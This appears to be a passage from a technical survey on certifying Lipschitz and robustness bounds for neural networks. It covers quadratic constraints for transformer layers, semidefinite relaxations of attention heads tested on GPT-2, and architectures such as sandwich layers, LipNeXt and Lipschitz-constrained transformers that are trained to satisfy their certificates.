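The known limits on the variables determine how much the bound loosens. In SDP-FO, the eigenvalue penalty is proportional to the number of activations. If some variables form a vector inside a ball, Ataei's formula counts the whole vector once rather than once per coordinate, because the squares of the coordinates sum to at most the squared radius.

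On heads from the language model GPT-2, the safe value exceeded the solver's own dual value by a median of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. With the repair, the solver could stop at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which made it five times faster. The repair also applies to programs that have no strictly feasible point.

Xu and Sivaranjani use a different safeguard in ECLipsE-Gen-Local. After solving the small program for a layer, they check whether the returned weights satisfy the matrix inequality. If not, they switch to a simpler version of the method for that layer and, if necessary, to the closed-form weights. This keeps the bound valid but makes it somewhat looser, and the check still uses rounded arithmetic.

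A formally verified certifier would remove that remaining doubt. It has a machine-checked proof that every bound it accepts is correct, so users need not trust the solver or the eigenvalue routine. The exact weights for the one-neuron example show what such a certifier could check:

1 − z = ½(1 − z)² + ½(x − z)² + ½(1 − x²) − z(z − x).

The squares are nonnegative, x² is at most 1, and the last term is zero for a ReLU. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the identity, and a proof checker such as Lean can do this with exact fractions. For a larger program, one can round the solver's weights to fractions, loosen the bound slightly to leave room for the rounding, and factorise the matrix exactly. The fractions can become very long during factorisation, so this is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. The certifier must also account for rounding inside the network, because the identity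 describes a network with exact real numbers and a deployed network computes with rounded ones.

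## Which quadratic constraints hold for the layers of a transformer?

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Each of its blocks updates these vectors in two steps. First, attention updates each token's vector using information from other tokens' vectors. Then a small feedforward network processes each vector separately. In most designs, a normalisation rescales the vectors before each step, and a residual connection adds the step's result to its input. In some models, a router sends each token's vector to a few of many feedforward networks, called experts.

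LipSDP needs an incremental quadratic constraint for every nonlinear operation. In the table, d is the change in an operation's input and e is the change in its output. For a product, a and b are the changes in the two signals.

| Operation | Constraint | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 | (e + 0.13d)(1.13d − e) ≥ 0 | all inputs |
| Softmax | eᵀ(d − 2e) ≥ 0 | all inputs |
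| Normalisation with stabilising constant ε | eᵀ(d − √ε e) ≥ 0 | all inputs |
| Product of two signals | 2R²(\|a\|² + \|b\|²) − e² ≥ 0 | signals of length at most R |
| Choice of the top k experts | none with a finite gain | – |

### Softmax

The softmax turns scores u₁, …, uₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

sᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ).

Each attention weight depends on every score, so the constraint for single neurons fails, and a valid constraint has to cover the whole vector. For example, let d₁ and e₁ be the changes in the first score and the first weight. The single-neuron constraint requires e₁(d₁ − e₁) ≥ 0. Raising only the second score lowers the first weight while d₁ = 0, so the left side equals −e₁², which is negative.

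Fazlyab and colleagues found a quadratic constraint for the softmax in 2019 by treating it as the gradient of the convex function log Σ exp(uⱼ). They bounded its slope between 0 and 1 in every direction, so that eᵀ(d − e) ≥ 0, where d is the change in the input and e is the resulting change in the output. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) lowered the upper bound to 1/2 for the Euclidean norm. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proved the same bound for all the usual vector norms and showed that it cannot be lowered.

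For Euclidean lengths, a short calculation gives the constraint. The matrix of derivatives of the softmax is J = diag(s) − ssᵀ. For any direction z,

zᵀJz = Σ sᵢzᵢ² − (Σ sᵢzᵢ)²,

which is the variance of the entries of z when entry i has probability sᵢ. A variance is never negative, and it is at most a quarter of the squared range, (max z − min z)²/4. Since (p − q)² ≤ 2(p² + q²) for any two numbers, this is at most |z|²/2. The eigenvalues of J therefore lie between 0 and 1/2.

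For two score vectors that differ by d, the weights differ by e = J̄d, where J̄ is the average of J along the line between them. J̄ is symmetric and its eigenvalues also lie between 0 and 1/2, so

eᵀ(d − 2e) = dᵀJ̄(I − 2J̄)d ≥ 0.

The limit of 1/2 is exact. With only two scores, both equal, raising one by a small δ and lowering the other by δ changes their weights by δ/2 and −δ/2. Nair mentions an earlier paper that reported a limit of 1/4, and a certificate based on that value would be invalid.

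For a classifier softmax(Wx), the new constraint lowers the provable Lipschitz bound from ‖W‖ to ‖W‖/2. The constraint is still coarse, because all n outputs of a softmax share one multiplier weight. A head that processes 1,000 tokens, each attending to itself and all earlier ones, computes 500,500 attention weights, but the constraint has only 1,000 multiplier weights, one for each softmax.

### Attention has no finite gain

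An attention head multiplies each token by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is

qᵢᵀkⱼ / √D_k,

where D_k is the number of entries in a key. The softmax turns token i's scores into weights, and the head averages the values with these weights. Each block runs several heads side by side and combines their outputs with a matrix W_O.

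Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, single out attention as the exception among the standard layers of feedforward networks, which otherwise have finite Lipschitz constants. The proof comes from Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, and three tokens with one entry each are enough to follow it. Let the tokens be x, t and −t, and let all the matrices equal 1. At x = 0, all three scores of the first token are zero, so it attends equally to every token and its output is their average, 0. If x rises slightly, the score of the token t rises by xt and that of −t falls by the same amount. The output then grows at the rate

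(1 + 2t²)/3.

This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. In general, it grows with the variance of the other tokens, which is unbounded. Kim and colleagues prove that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, even with biases added to the queries and keys.

The true constant is infinite, so no method could prove a finite bound, even with a tighter relaxation. The two remaining options are to redesign attention, which the next section discusses, or to restrict its inputs.

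### Bounds for tokens of limited length

The trouble comes from the product of query and key. When both change, the product changes by

q'ᵀk' − qᵀk = ½(q + q')ᵀ(k' − k) + ½(k + k')ᵀ(q' − q).

If no query or key is longer than R, their dot product changes by at most R times the sum of the lengths of the changes in the query and the key. Squaring this bound gives the table's constraint for products.

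Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, bounds a complete attention layer in a similar way. Suppose that no token is longer than r, and measure a change in the text by the token that moves furthest. The output of a head changes for two reasons. The values move, and since the head averages them, this contributes at most ‖W_V‖. The weights also move. A unit change in the tokens changes each score by at most 2r‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√D_k. If no score changes by more than some amount, the changes in the weights add up to at most that amount. The values that the head averages have length at most r‖W_V‖. Together, the heads have a Lipschitz constant of at most

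‖W_O‖ Σ ‖W_V‖ (1 + 2r²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√D_k),

where the sum runs over the heads.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 heads per block, 768 entries per token and 64 per key. A normalised token has length at most √768, about 28, before the model applies its learned scaling. If every matrix had norm 1, the bound would be 12 × (1 + 192) = 2,316, almost all of it from the attention weights rather than the values.

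This bound does not include the length of the text because it measures only the change in the token that moves furthest. LipSDP measures the Euclidean norm of the changes to all tokens together, and converting to that norm can increase the bound by a factor of √L for L tokens. The bounds collected in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

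Knowing the attention pattern at a particular input can reduce the second term. Emadi shows that it shrinks by the factor

θ = 4 max p(1 − p),

where p ranges over the total weight of every possible group of tokens. If some group holds exactly half of the weight, θ is 1 and nothing improves. If one token holds 90 per cent, θ is 0.36. In three training runs of models with 774 million parameters, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174. The median of a lower bound on θ nevertheless stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer sampled. Attention can thus become much more concentrated without becoming easier to certify, unless a single token dominates.

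### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. Without the learned scaling and shift, which are linear, it computes

f(x) = Px / √(|Px|²/D + ε),

where P subtracts the mean and D is the number of entries. This function is the gradient of D√(|Px|²/D + ε), which is convex, so the argument for the softmax applies again. The derivatives form a symmetric matrix. As Emadi's calculation shows, its eigenvalues are at most 1 divided by the square root in the formula, and that root is at least √ε. The slopes therefore lie between 0 and 1/√ε, which gives

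eᵀ(d − √ε e) ≥ 0.

The same derivation without P covers RMSNorm, a variant that skips subtracting the mean.

A token whose entries are all equal attains the upper limit, which is about 316 for ε = 0.00001, as in the earlier bound for compressed state-space models. For a token whose entries have variance 1, the slope is close to 1. A global certificate has to allow for a zero-variance token even if the model never produces one. If the variance stays above some v throughout a region of inputs, a local certificate can use 1/√(v + ε) as the upper limit instead.

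Normalisation also helps, because it limits the length of its output whatever the input. If a network normalises tokens before each attention layer, Emadi's bound is finite for every input that attention receives. The whole network then has a finite Lipschitz constant, although attention alone does not.

The finite number can be absurdly large. Emadi bounds a block by

(1 + L_N L_A)(1 + L_N L_F),

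where L_N, L_A and L_F are the constants of normalisation, attention and the feedforward network. With L_N = 316, the value of 2,316 from above for L_A and L_F = 1, a single block gets a bound of about 230 million, and 12 blocks get about 10¹⁰⁰. A semidefinite program that links the layers could improve on this product, but it would start from the same constraints, with the same slope of 316 at every normalisation.

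### Gated units

Many newer transformers use gated units in their feedforward networks. A gated unit multiplies two signals that both depend on the token, for example

f(x) = (Ux) · φ(Gx),

where U and G are rows of weights and φ is an activation function. With one input, U = G = 1 and φ = ReLU, this is x² for positive x. Its slope, 2x, has no limit, so a gated unit has no finite global gain either.

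As with attention, normalising the input to the gated unit limits the size of its two signals. If neither signal exceeds R in size, their product has slope at most √2 R. For a normalised token of length 28 and weight rows of length 1, this limit is about 39, and each gated layer can contribute that much to a bound on the whole network.

The product constraint keeps only the largest possible slope and discards the product's direction. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues loses less information, because z = xy is an entry of its matrix of products and its only loss comes from dropping the rank condition. However, that relaxation bounds the output over a given set of inputs and does not yield a global Lipschitz constant.

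### Routing to experts

A router gives each expert a score and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. With k = 1 and two experts that have constant outputs 1 and −1 and scores x and −x, the output is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Changing x from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the output by 2, and so does any smaller change across zero. A router can therefore have an infinite slope on any set that contains a tie between scores, however small, whereas attention and gated units have finite slopes on any bounded set.

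*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the same behaviour when the router's parameters change. The weights of the chosen experts vary smoothly while the choice of experts stays the same, and may jump when that choice changes. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) also finds that routers with similar parameters can choose different experts when the experts' scores are almost tied.

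A global Lipschitz certificate is therefore impossible for a network with such a router, unless tied experts always agree or no token can reach a tie. A local certificate must first prove that the choice of experts cannot change. This is easy for a linear router. Suppose the lowest chosen score exceeds the highest rejected score by m, and the distance between any two experts' router weight vectors is at most g. Then no perturbation of the router's input shorter than m/g can change the choice. Within that radius, the layer is a smooth combination of the same k experts.

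These radii can be small in practice. *L2R* (2026) reports that when Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 was added to the inputs of an ordinary linear router, the top expert stayed the same in 97.4 per cent of cases. At that rate, the top expert would change for two or three tokens of a 100-token prompt in a single layer. The noise was random, so a worst-case perturbation of the same size would change at least as many.

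*CertMoE* (2026) certifies the choice of experts statistically instead. It hides random parts of the text many times and records how often the router picks each expert. It then proves, with high probability, that changing a limited number of tokens cannot bring in an expert from outside a certified pool. The router may still switch between experts in the pool, and the guarantee does not provide an inequality that a semidefinite program could use.

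### What makes an attention head hard to certify

The constraints above treat softmax and products as separate operations. Ataei's November 2026 paper instead analyses a whole attention head. Each token may vary within a ball or a box around its original value, where a box lets each entry vary separately within an interval. The paper aims to bound the head's output in one chosen direction, such as the one that favours one next word over another.

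The softmax turns out not to be the hard part. Let hⱼ be the value of token j in the chosen direction and sⱼ its score. The output is

Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ),

and it exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so a computer can maximise each term separately and adjust λ until the largest possible sum is zero. That λ is the exact worst case. On GPT-2, the calculation took a median of 0.13 seconds per case. If each token can only take values from a list, such as synonyms of a word, repeating the method for every possible query gives the exact answer.

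Finding an attention head's worst-case output over a box of inputs is NP-hard when the query and the keys vary together, even with two tokens, because the score depends on their product. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Two tokens with entries of ±1 can represent the division, and their score measures the size of the cut. The head's output increases with that score, so finding the worst case would solve the maximum-cut problem.

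Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 0.5 per cent of the output's range when the score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. The GPT-2 tests use balls, and Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is over balls with more tokens or varying values, so the hardness results do not explain the errors in those tests.

### An error that shrinks with the square of the radius

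Ataei's relaxation puts the pairwise products among all token perturbations and attention weights into one matrix. As in the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, this matrix must be positive semidefinite but need not have rank one. The score and each attention weight multiplied by its value are both sums of these products.

The softmax also needs a constraint linking each attention weight a to its logarithm t, a = exp(t). The relaxation enforces a ≥ exp(t) exactly with an exponential cone, a convex set that some interior-point solvers can handle alongside semidefinite constraints. It bounds a from above by the straight line joining the two ends of the exponential curve over the range of t. If this range has width w, the line lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest value of a.

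For small perturbations, w is proportional to the radius, so this error shrinks with the square of the radius. The other two sources of error do the same, because each is a product of two factors that shrink with the radius. One is the product of the query's perturbation and a key's perturbation, and the other is the product of a weight's change and the change in that weight's token.

The head's output moves in proportion to the radius, so halving the radius quarters the error and halves it relative to the output's movement. A simpler certificate by Ataei lets attention weights and values vary independently, so it can combine a token's most favourable value with its most favourable weight even if no single input produces both. Its error therefore remains a roughly constant fraction of the output's movement, however small the radius. Ataei also gives an example in which the full relaxation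 has an error of exactly second order, so a better analysis of the same relaxation could not improve the rate.

### Tests on GPT-2

Ataei tested all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens, letting each token's vector vary within a ball whose radius is a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The table covers heads that attend to 5 tokens, with a varying query. It gives the median gap between each bound and the value at the worst input that a search found, as a percentage of the range over which the output can move.

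| Radius, % of token length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Independent weights and values | Full relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 217 | 172 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

The full relaxation gave a tighter bound than CROWN in all 5,760 cases. CROWN's gap was a median of 8 times as large as the full relaxation's at the smallest radius and 22 times as large at the largest. At a radius of 1 per cent, CROWN overstated the worst case by more than twice the output's range. Its error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius in these tests, but it started much larger. With the query fixed, where the exact worst case is known, CROWN's gap was 4 to 5 times as large as the full relaxation's.

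CROWN needed at most about 0.02 seconds per case. The full relaxation, with a varying query, took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13, which is close to cubic growth. These times were measured after an exact reduction from 768 coordinates per token to 192, which is possible because a GPT-2 head depends on each token only through its query, key and value, with 64 entries each. The reduced matrix has 966 rows for 5 tokens and 2,510 for 13. Passing the program to the solver in direct form kept memory below 18 gigabytes, while a general modelling tool used up 186 gigabytes on a single case with 9 tokens.

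Ataei proposes a sparser version with one small matrix per key, whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens. The same formula bounds its error, but Ataei did not measure how much accuracy it loses in practice.

The radii in the table are small because GPT-2's attention is so sensitive. At a radius of 0.1 per cent, the widest range of t in the median case was 0.24, and the straight line overstates a weight by at most 0.6 per cent of its largest value. At 1 per cent, in tests that also included 9 and 13 tokens, the median width was 2.65 and the line could overstate a weight by 28 per cent. Only 37 per cent of cases at that radius had a gap below a tenth of the output's range. On one prompt at the same radius, splitting the range of a score into halves and certifying each half separately reduced the median gap from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent, using up to 24 solves per head.

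Each of these certificates covers a single head, and the semidefinite tests used sequences of at most 13 tokens. The perturbations apply to tokens after normalisation, so the certificates do not cover the steep slopes of normalisation near zero variance. They also leave out the feedforward network and any later block. A bound on the whole model's response to a changed prompt would have to account for all of these. The solver's rounding errors are a smaller concern because the reported values include the safe dual bound from the previous section.

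### Why bounding one operation at a time loses so much

CROWN's disadvantage grows when the computation contains more operations, and a sum of squares shows why. Let x be a vector with n entries and length at most 1, and bound

x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ².

The true maximum is 1. A method that treats one operation at a time replaces each square by a linear function that lies above it for xᵢ between −1 and 1. This function is at least 1 at both ends, so it is also at least 1 at xᵢ = 0, where the square is zero. The sum of the n functions is therefore at least n at x = 0, whatever their slopes. A semidefinite relaxation represents all the squares with a single matrix whose trace is at most 1, so it gives the exact maximum.

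Products cause the same problem. If x can move up to p from zero and y up to q, any linear upper bound on xy is at least pq at x = y = 0, where xy itself is 0. Operations of opposite sign loosen the bounds further, because a method that bounds x² and −x² separately cannot cancel them.

Ataei measured this loss on whole GPT-2 blocks by perturbing one token at the input of a block. Most of the resulting change is linear in the perturbation, and bound propagation can follow that part accurately. For small perturbations, the rest of the change is a quadratic function with a matrix H₀, and its maximum on a ball of radius ρ is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H₀. A method that bounds one operation at a time must instead allow for the separate maximum of every operation.

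The sum of these separate maxima exceeded the true maximum by a median factor of 140, with a range of 33 to 722. Part of this factor comes from the number of directions in which the remainder can grow. The sum of the positive eigenvalues of H₀ was a median of 11 times the largest one, just as the sum of squares above loosens the bound by a factor of n. The rest, a factor of about 14, comes from terms that do not cancel and from products whose two signals peak for different perturbations. The activation functions of the feedforward network and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79 to 92 per cent of the sum.

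CROWN's actual bounds were even looser. At radii up to 0.1 per cent, they were 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of separate maxima. Predicted and measured looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98 across the cases at these radii.

The factor of 140 applies only to the remainder. When the linear part dominates, the bound on the block's total output is much tighter. Ataei computed the true maximum from H₀ and a search over inputs, which does not provide a certificate, and did not run the semidefinite relaxation on a complete block. That relaxation could remove much of the factor, but its matrix would need to include both the attention heads and the feedforward network's neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per token in each block.

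## Can a network be built to satisfy its certificate?

LipSDP takes a trained network and searches for constraint weights that prove a bound. An engineer can instead fix the bound before training and allow only networks for which a proof exists. This is difficult because the network's weights W and the constraint weights T are then both unknown, and the LipSDP inequality contains their product. Pauli and colleagues trained networks with the inequality as a constraint, but such methods need projections or barrier functions that become a bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons, according to Wang and Manchester (2023) in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*. Wang and Manchester propose a direct parameterisation, a formula that turns any list of numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the numbers freely, with no semidefinite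 program to solve during or after training.

### Deriving a layer from the LipSDP inequality

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive such a formula for a single layer with a residual connection. In the notation used here, the layer is

h(x) = x − 2WTφ(Wᵀx + b),

where φ is ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid and T is diagonal with positive entries. The layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if WᵀW ⪯ T⁻¹. To see why, let x change by d and the activations by e. The output then changes by d − 2WTe, and

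|d − 2WTe|² = |d|² − 4dᵀWTe + 4eᵀTWᵀWTe.

The condition on W makes the last term at most 4eᵀTe. The right-hand side is therefore at most

|d|² − 4eᵀT(Wᵀd − e),

and the incremental quadratic constraint for slopes between 0 and 1 makes the subtracted term nonnegative. The output changes by no more than the input.

It remains to find a T that works for every W. Araujo and colleagues set

1/tᵢ = Σⱼ |(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ,

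with one extra trainable number qᵢ > 0 per neuron. In the matrix T⁻¹ − WᵀW, after a rescaling by the qᵢ, each diagonal entry then equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With one input, one neuron, W = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives t = 1, and the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

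A poor choice of T leaves the bound at 1 but limits what the layer can compute, so conservatism now appears as lost accuracy instead of a loose bound. Suppose WᵀW is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. An older design, the convex potential layer, uses the same t for all neurons, here 1/100. The second output is then x₂ − 0.02ReLU(x₂), which is almost the identity. The formula above gives the second neuron t = 1, and its output is −|x₂|.

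The guarantee also depends on the code following the formula exactly. Araujo and colleagues originally added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If qᵢ shrinks to 10⁻⁶ in the one-neuron layer, t doubles and the layer becomes x − 4ReLU(x), which has slope −3 for positive x. Kai Hu and colleagues found the error, and the corrected results were lower. For the largest network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 fell from 27.3 to about 21 per cent.

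In October 2026, Brau and colleagues reviewed ten years of such networks and described a worse case. The reference code for another design, GloRo, certified a model on 98.42 per cent of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of them. The researchers who showed this built a formally verified certifier to replace the flawed one.

### Parameterising the whole network

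A network has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if every layer does, but this layer-by-layer bound can be loose, as can the bounds from applying LipSDP to separate pieces of a network. Wang and Manchester avoid this loss by parameterising the LipSDP inequality for all layers together. Any matrix of the form PPᵀ is positive semidefinite, so they build the LipSDP matrix as such a product and read the network's weights off its blocks. The hard part is choosing P so that the product has zeros where the LipSDP matrix requires them, which they do with the Cayley transform, a formula that turns an arbitrary matrix into one with orthonormal columns.

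The result is equivalent to a chain of sandwich layers,

h → √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b),

where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I and Ψ is diagonal with positive entries. The parameterisation is complete, meaning that it can produce every feedforward network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality for the chosen bound. It therefore adds no conservatism to LipSDP, although it inherits LipSDP's own.

Wang and Manchester fitted a square wave with networks limited to slope 10. The steepest slope they found in the sandwich network was 94 per cent of the limit, compared with 68 per cent for the layers of Araujo and colleagues and 65 per cent for orthogonal layers. In a sandwich network with a limit of 1, the simplest bound, the product of the layers' norms, would have been 65.9.

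On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7 per cent of the images at a radius of 36/255. A network of 1.1 billion parameters built from the layers of Araujo and colleagues certified about 23 per cent, and that figure predates the correction.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The same idea works for networks with memory. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) uses a linear plant in feedback with a layer of neurons. Leaving out the constant terms, the model is

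x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,  w = φ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u),

where x⁺ is the next state and u the input. Since w appears on both sides of the second equation, the computer has to solve for it at every time step. This is the "equilibrium" in the name.

The property to guarantee is contraction: two copies of the network that start in different states but receive the same input converge to the same behaviour. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives the matrix inequality. Multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by the constraint weights T, and write F = EA, B = EB₁, C = TC₁ and D = TD₁₁. The network is contracting if

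[E + Eᵀ − P, −F, −B; −Fᵀ, P, −Cᵀ; −Bᵀ, −C, 2T − D − Dᵀ] ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means positive definite. Multiplying from both sides by the differences in x⁺, x and w shows that the energy xᵀPx of the difference between the two copies falls at every step.

The inequality holds automatically if its left-hand side is set equal to XXᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity, where X is any matrix. The middle block is then P, and the off-diagonal blocks give F, B and C. The two remaining blocks determine only E + Eᵀ and D + Dᵀ, so suitable E and D always exist. Finding P took most of the computation in the analysis of a feedback loop, but here P is a by-product of training. For 1,000 states and 1,000 neurons, X can be a square matrix with 9 million entries, far fewer than in the Newton matrix of an interior-point method.

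Wang and Manchester nevertheless say that these parameterisations do not scale to large deep networks, because they use dense matrices and ignore the layer structure. Solving for w at every step also slows training. In 2025, Nicholas Barbara, Wang and Manchester replaced the implicit equation with an ordinary feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part then only has to be designed for a block with gain at most 1, however deep that network is. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) instead removes states while keeping both guarantees.

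### LipNeXt and a billion parameters

The largest networks with a built-in bound rely on a simpler argument. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters, built from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs.

1. It multiplies the channels at every image position by an orthogonal matrix.
2. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and undoes the first multiplication.
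3. It multiplies by another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve the distance between any two inputs, and absolute values cannot increase it, so the whole network has Lipschitz constant at most 1. The proof uses only norms, without multipliers or a semidefinite program. The shifts carry information between positions, so the network does not need attention.

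During training, each update multiplies an orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is a rotation. The updates are small, so two to four terms of the exponential series are usually enough. A singular value decomposition once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

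| Network | Parameters | Clean, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt leads BRONet by half a percentage point with 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet also trained on synthetic images.

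Tests on 400 of the classes show the effect of size more clearly. All these networks have 32 blocks and differ only in width, and the certified radius is 1.

| Parameters, approximate | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 130 million | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 256 million | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 1 billion | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling adds 1.6 to 2 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off in this range.

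Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding. The network applies 64 large matrices in sequence. If rounding raised the norm of each by 0.1 per cent, the true constant could be 1.07 instead of 1. Calculating a safe upper bound on each final matrix's norm would fix this with little extra computation.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

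Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so enforcing a bound on a transformer requires a different design. LipsFormer, an earlier attempt, replaces dot products with a scaled cosine similarity and changes the normalisation, but does not constrain the weight matrices during training. Its official code may also set the stabilising constant in one normalisation to zero, which would rule out a finite bound.

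Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained all the weight matrices throughout training. They removed normalisation, modified attention and reweighted the residual connections. They used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm. If weight decay multiplies a matrix by 1 − λη before each update, and the update adds at most η to its norm, the norm can never grow beyond 1/λ. Multiplying and adding the components' Lipschitz constants then gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole model.

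Newhouse and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 that predicted Shakespeare's text with 60 per cent accuracy. On internet text, their model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2 per cent, while an unconstrained model reached 39.4 per cent. When they relaxed the constraints enough to match that accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything.

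In practice, the model stayed far from that worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model. A tighter method than multiplying constants might therefore prove a much smaller bound. The measured activations do not show how much smaller, because they come from ordinary text rather than worst-case inputs. Brau and colleagues conclude that no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

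### Solving the program during training

Some safety requirements demand correct classification over an entire region of inputs, rather than a limit on sensitivity. *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) uses the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues inside the training loop to train a classifier for such a requirement. The data lie on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must never assign any point of the ball inside the smaller sphere to the outer class.

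One training method alternates between ADMM steps on the dual program and gradient steps on the network's weights. Any dual feasible point proves a bound, so the method doesn't have to solve the program to optimality after every weight update. Each ADMM step still requires an eigendecomposition.

The largest network had 40 inputs and 240 hidden neurons. Training took about 20 minutes on a laptop chip, and the final check took 163 seconds. Overall accuracy was 91.8 per cent. The network made no errors on the inner sphere, so it misclassified about 16 per cent of the outer one. α,β-CROWN needed more than two hours to verify a network with 10 inputs and timed out on all the larger ones, so the semidefinite bound was essential to this approach.

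When Soletskyi and Dalrymple replaced the spheres with the surfaces of boxes, accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent with two inputs to 61.7 per cent with five. They suspect that, for boxes, the relaxation is too loose to guide training.

The sphere task would also suit a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound. If f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and f(0) ≤ −1, then f cannot be positive anywhere in the ball of radius 1, so evaluating f(0) is enough to prove the property. The function |x| − 1 meets both conditions and separates the two spheres perfectly. Solving a program during training is more useful for properties that do not reduce to such a bound, but the experiments have not yet used more than a few hundred neurons.

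### What the built-in bound costs

Because the bound is known in advance, certifying a prediction takes one forward pass, but networks built this way are less accurate. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers get more than 80 per cent of images right, while the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt gets 57.0 per cent when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0 per cent when trained for the larger.

In principle, the constraint need not restrict networks so much. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same limit. Small networks can also have much lower Lipschitz bounds without losing accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two classifiers to the same 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 7,619 and the other with a bound of 15.2.

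The loss shrinks with scale, but slowly on ImageNet. Doubling the parameters from 1 billion to 2 billion raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points at the smaller radius. At that rate, reaching 80 per cent would take another 21 doublings, or about two million times as many parameters.

Adding training data may help more than adding parameters. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images, a network of 512 million parameters reached 55.8 per cent at that radius and 92.7 per cent clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent, but they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

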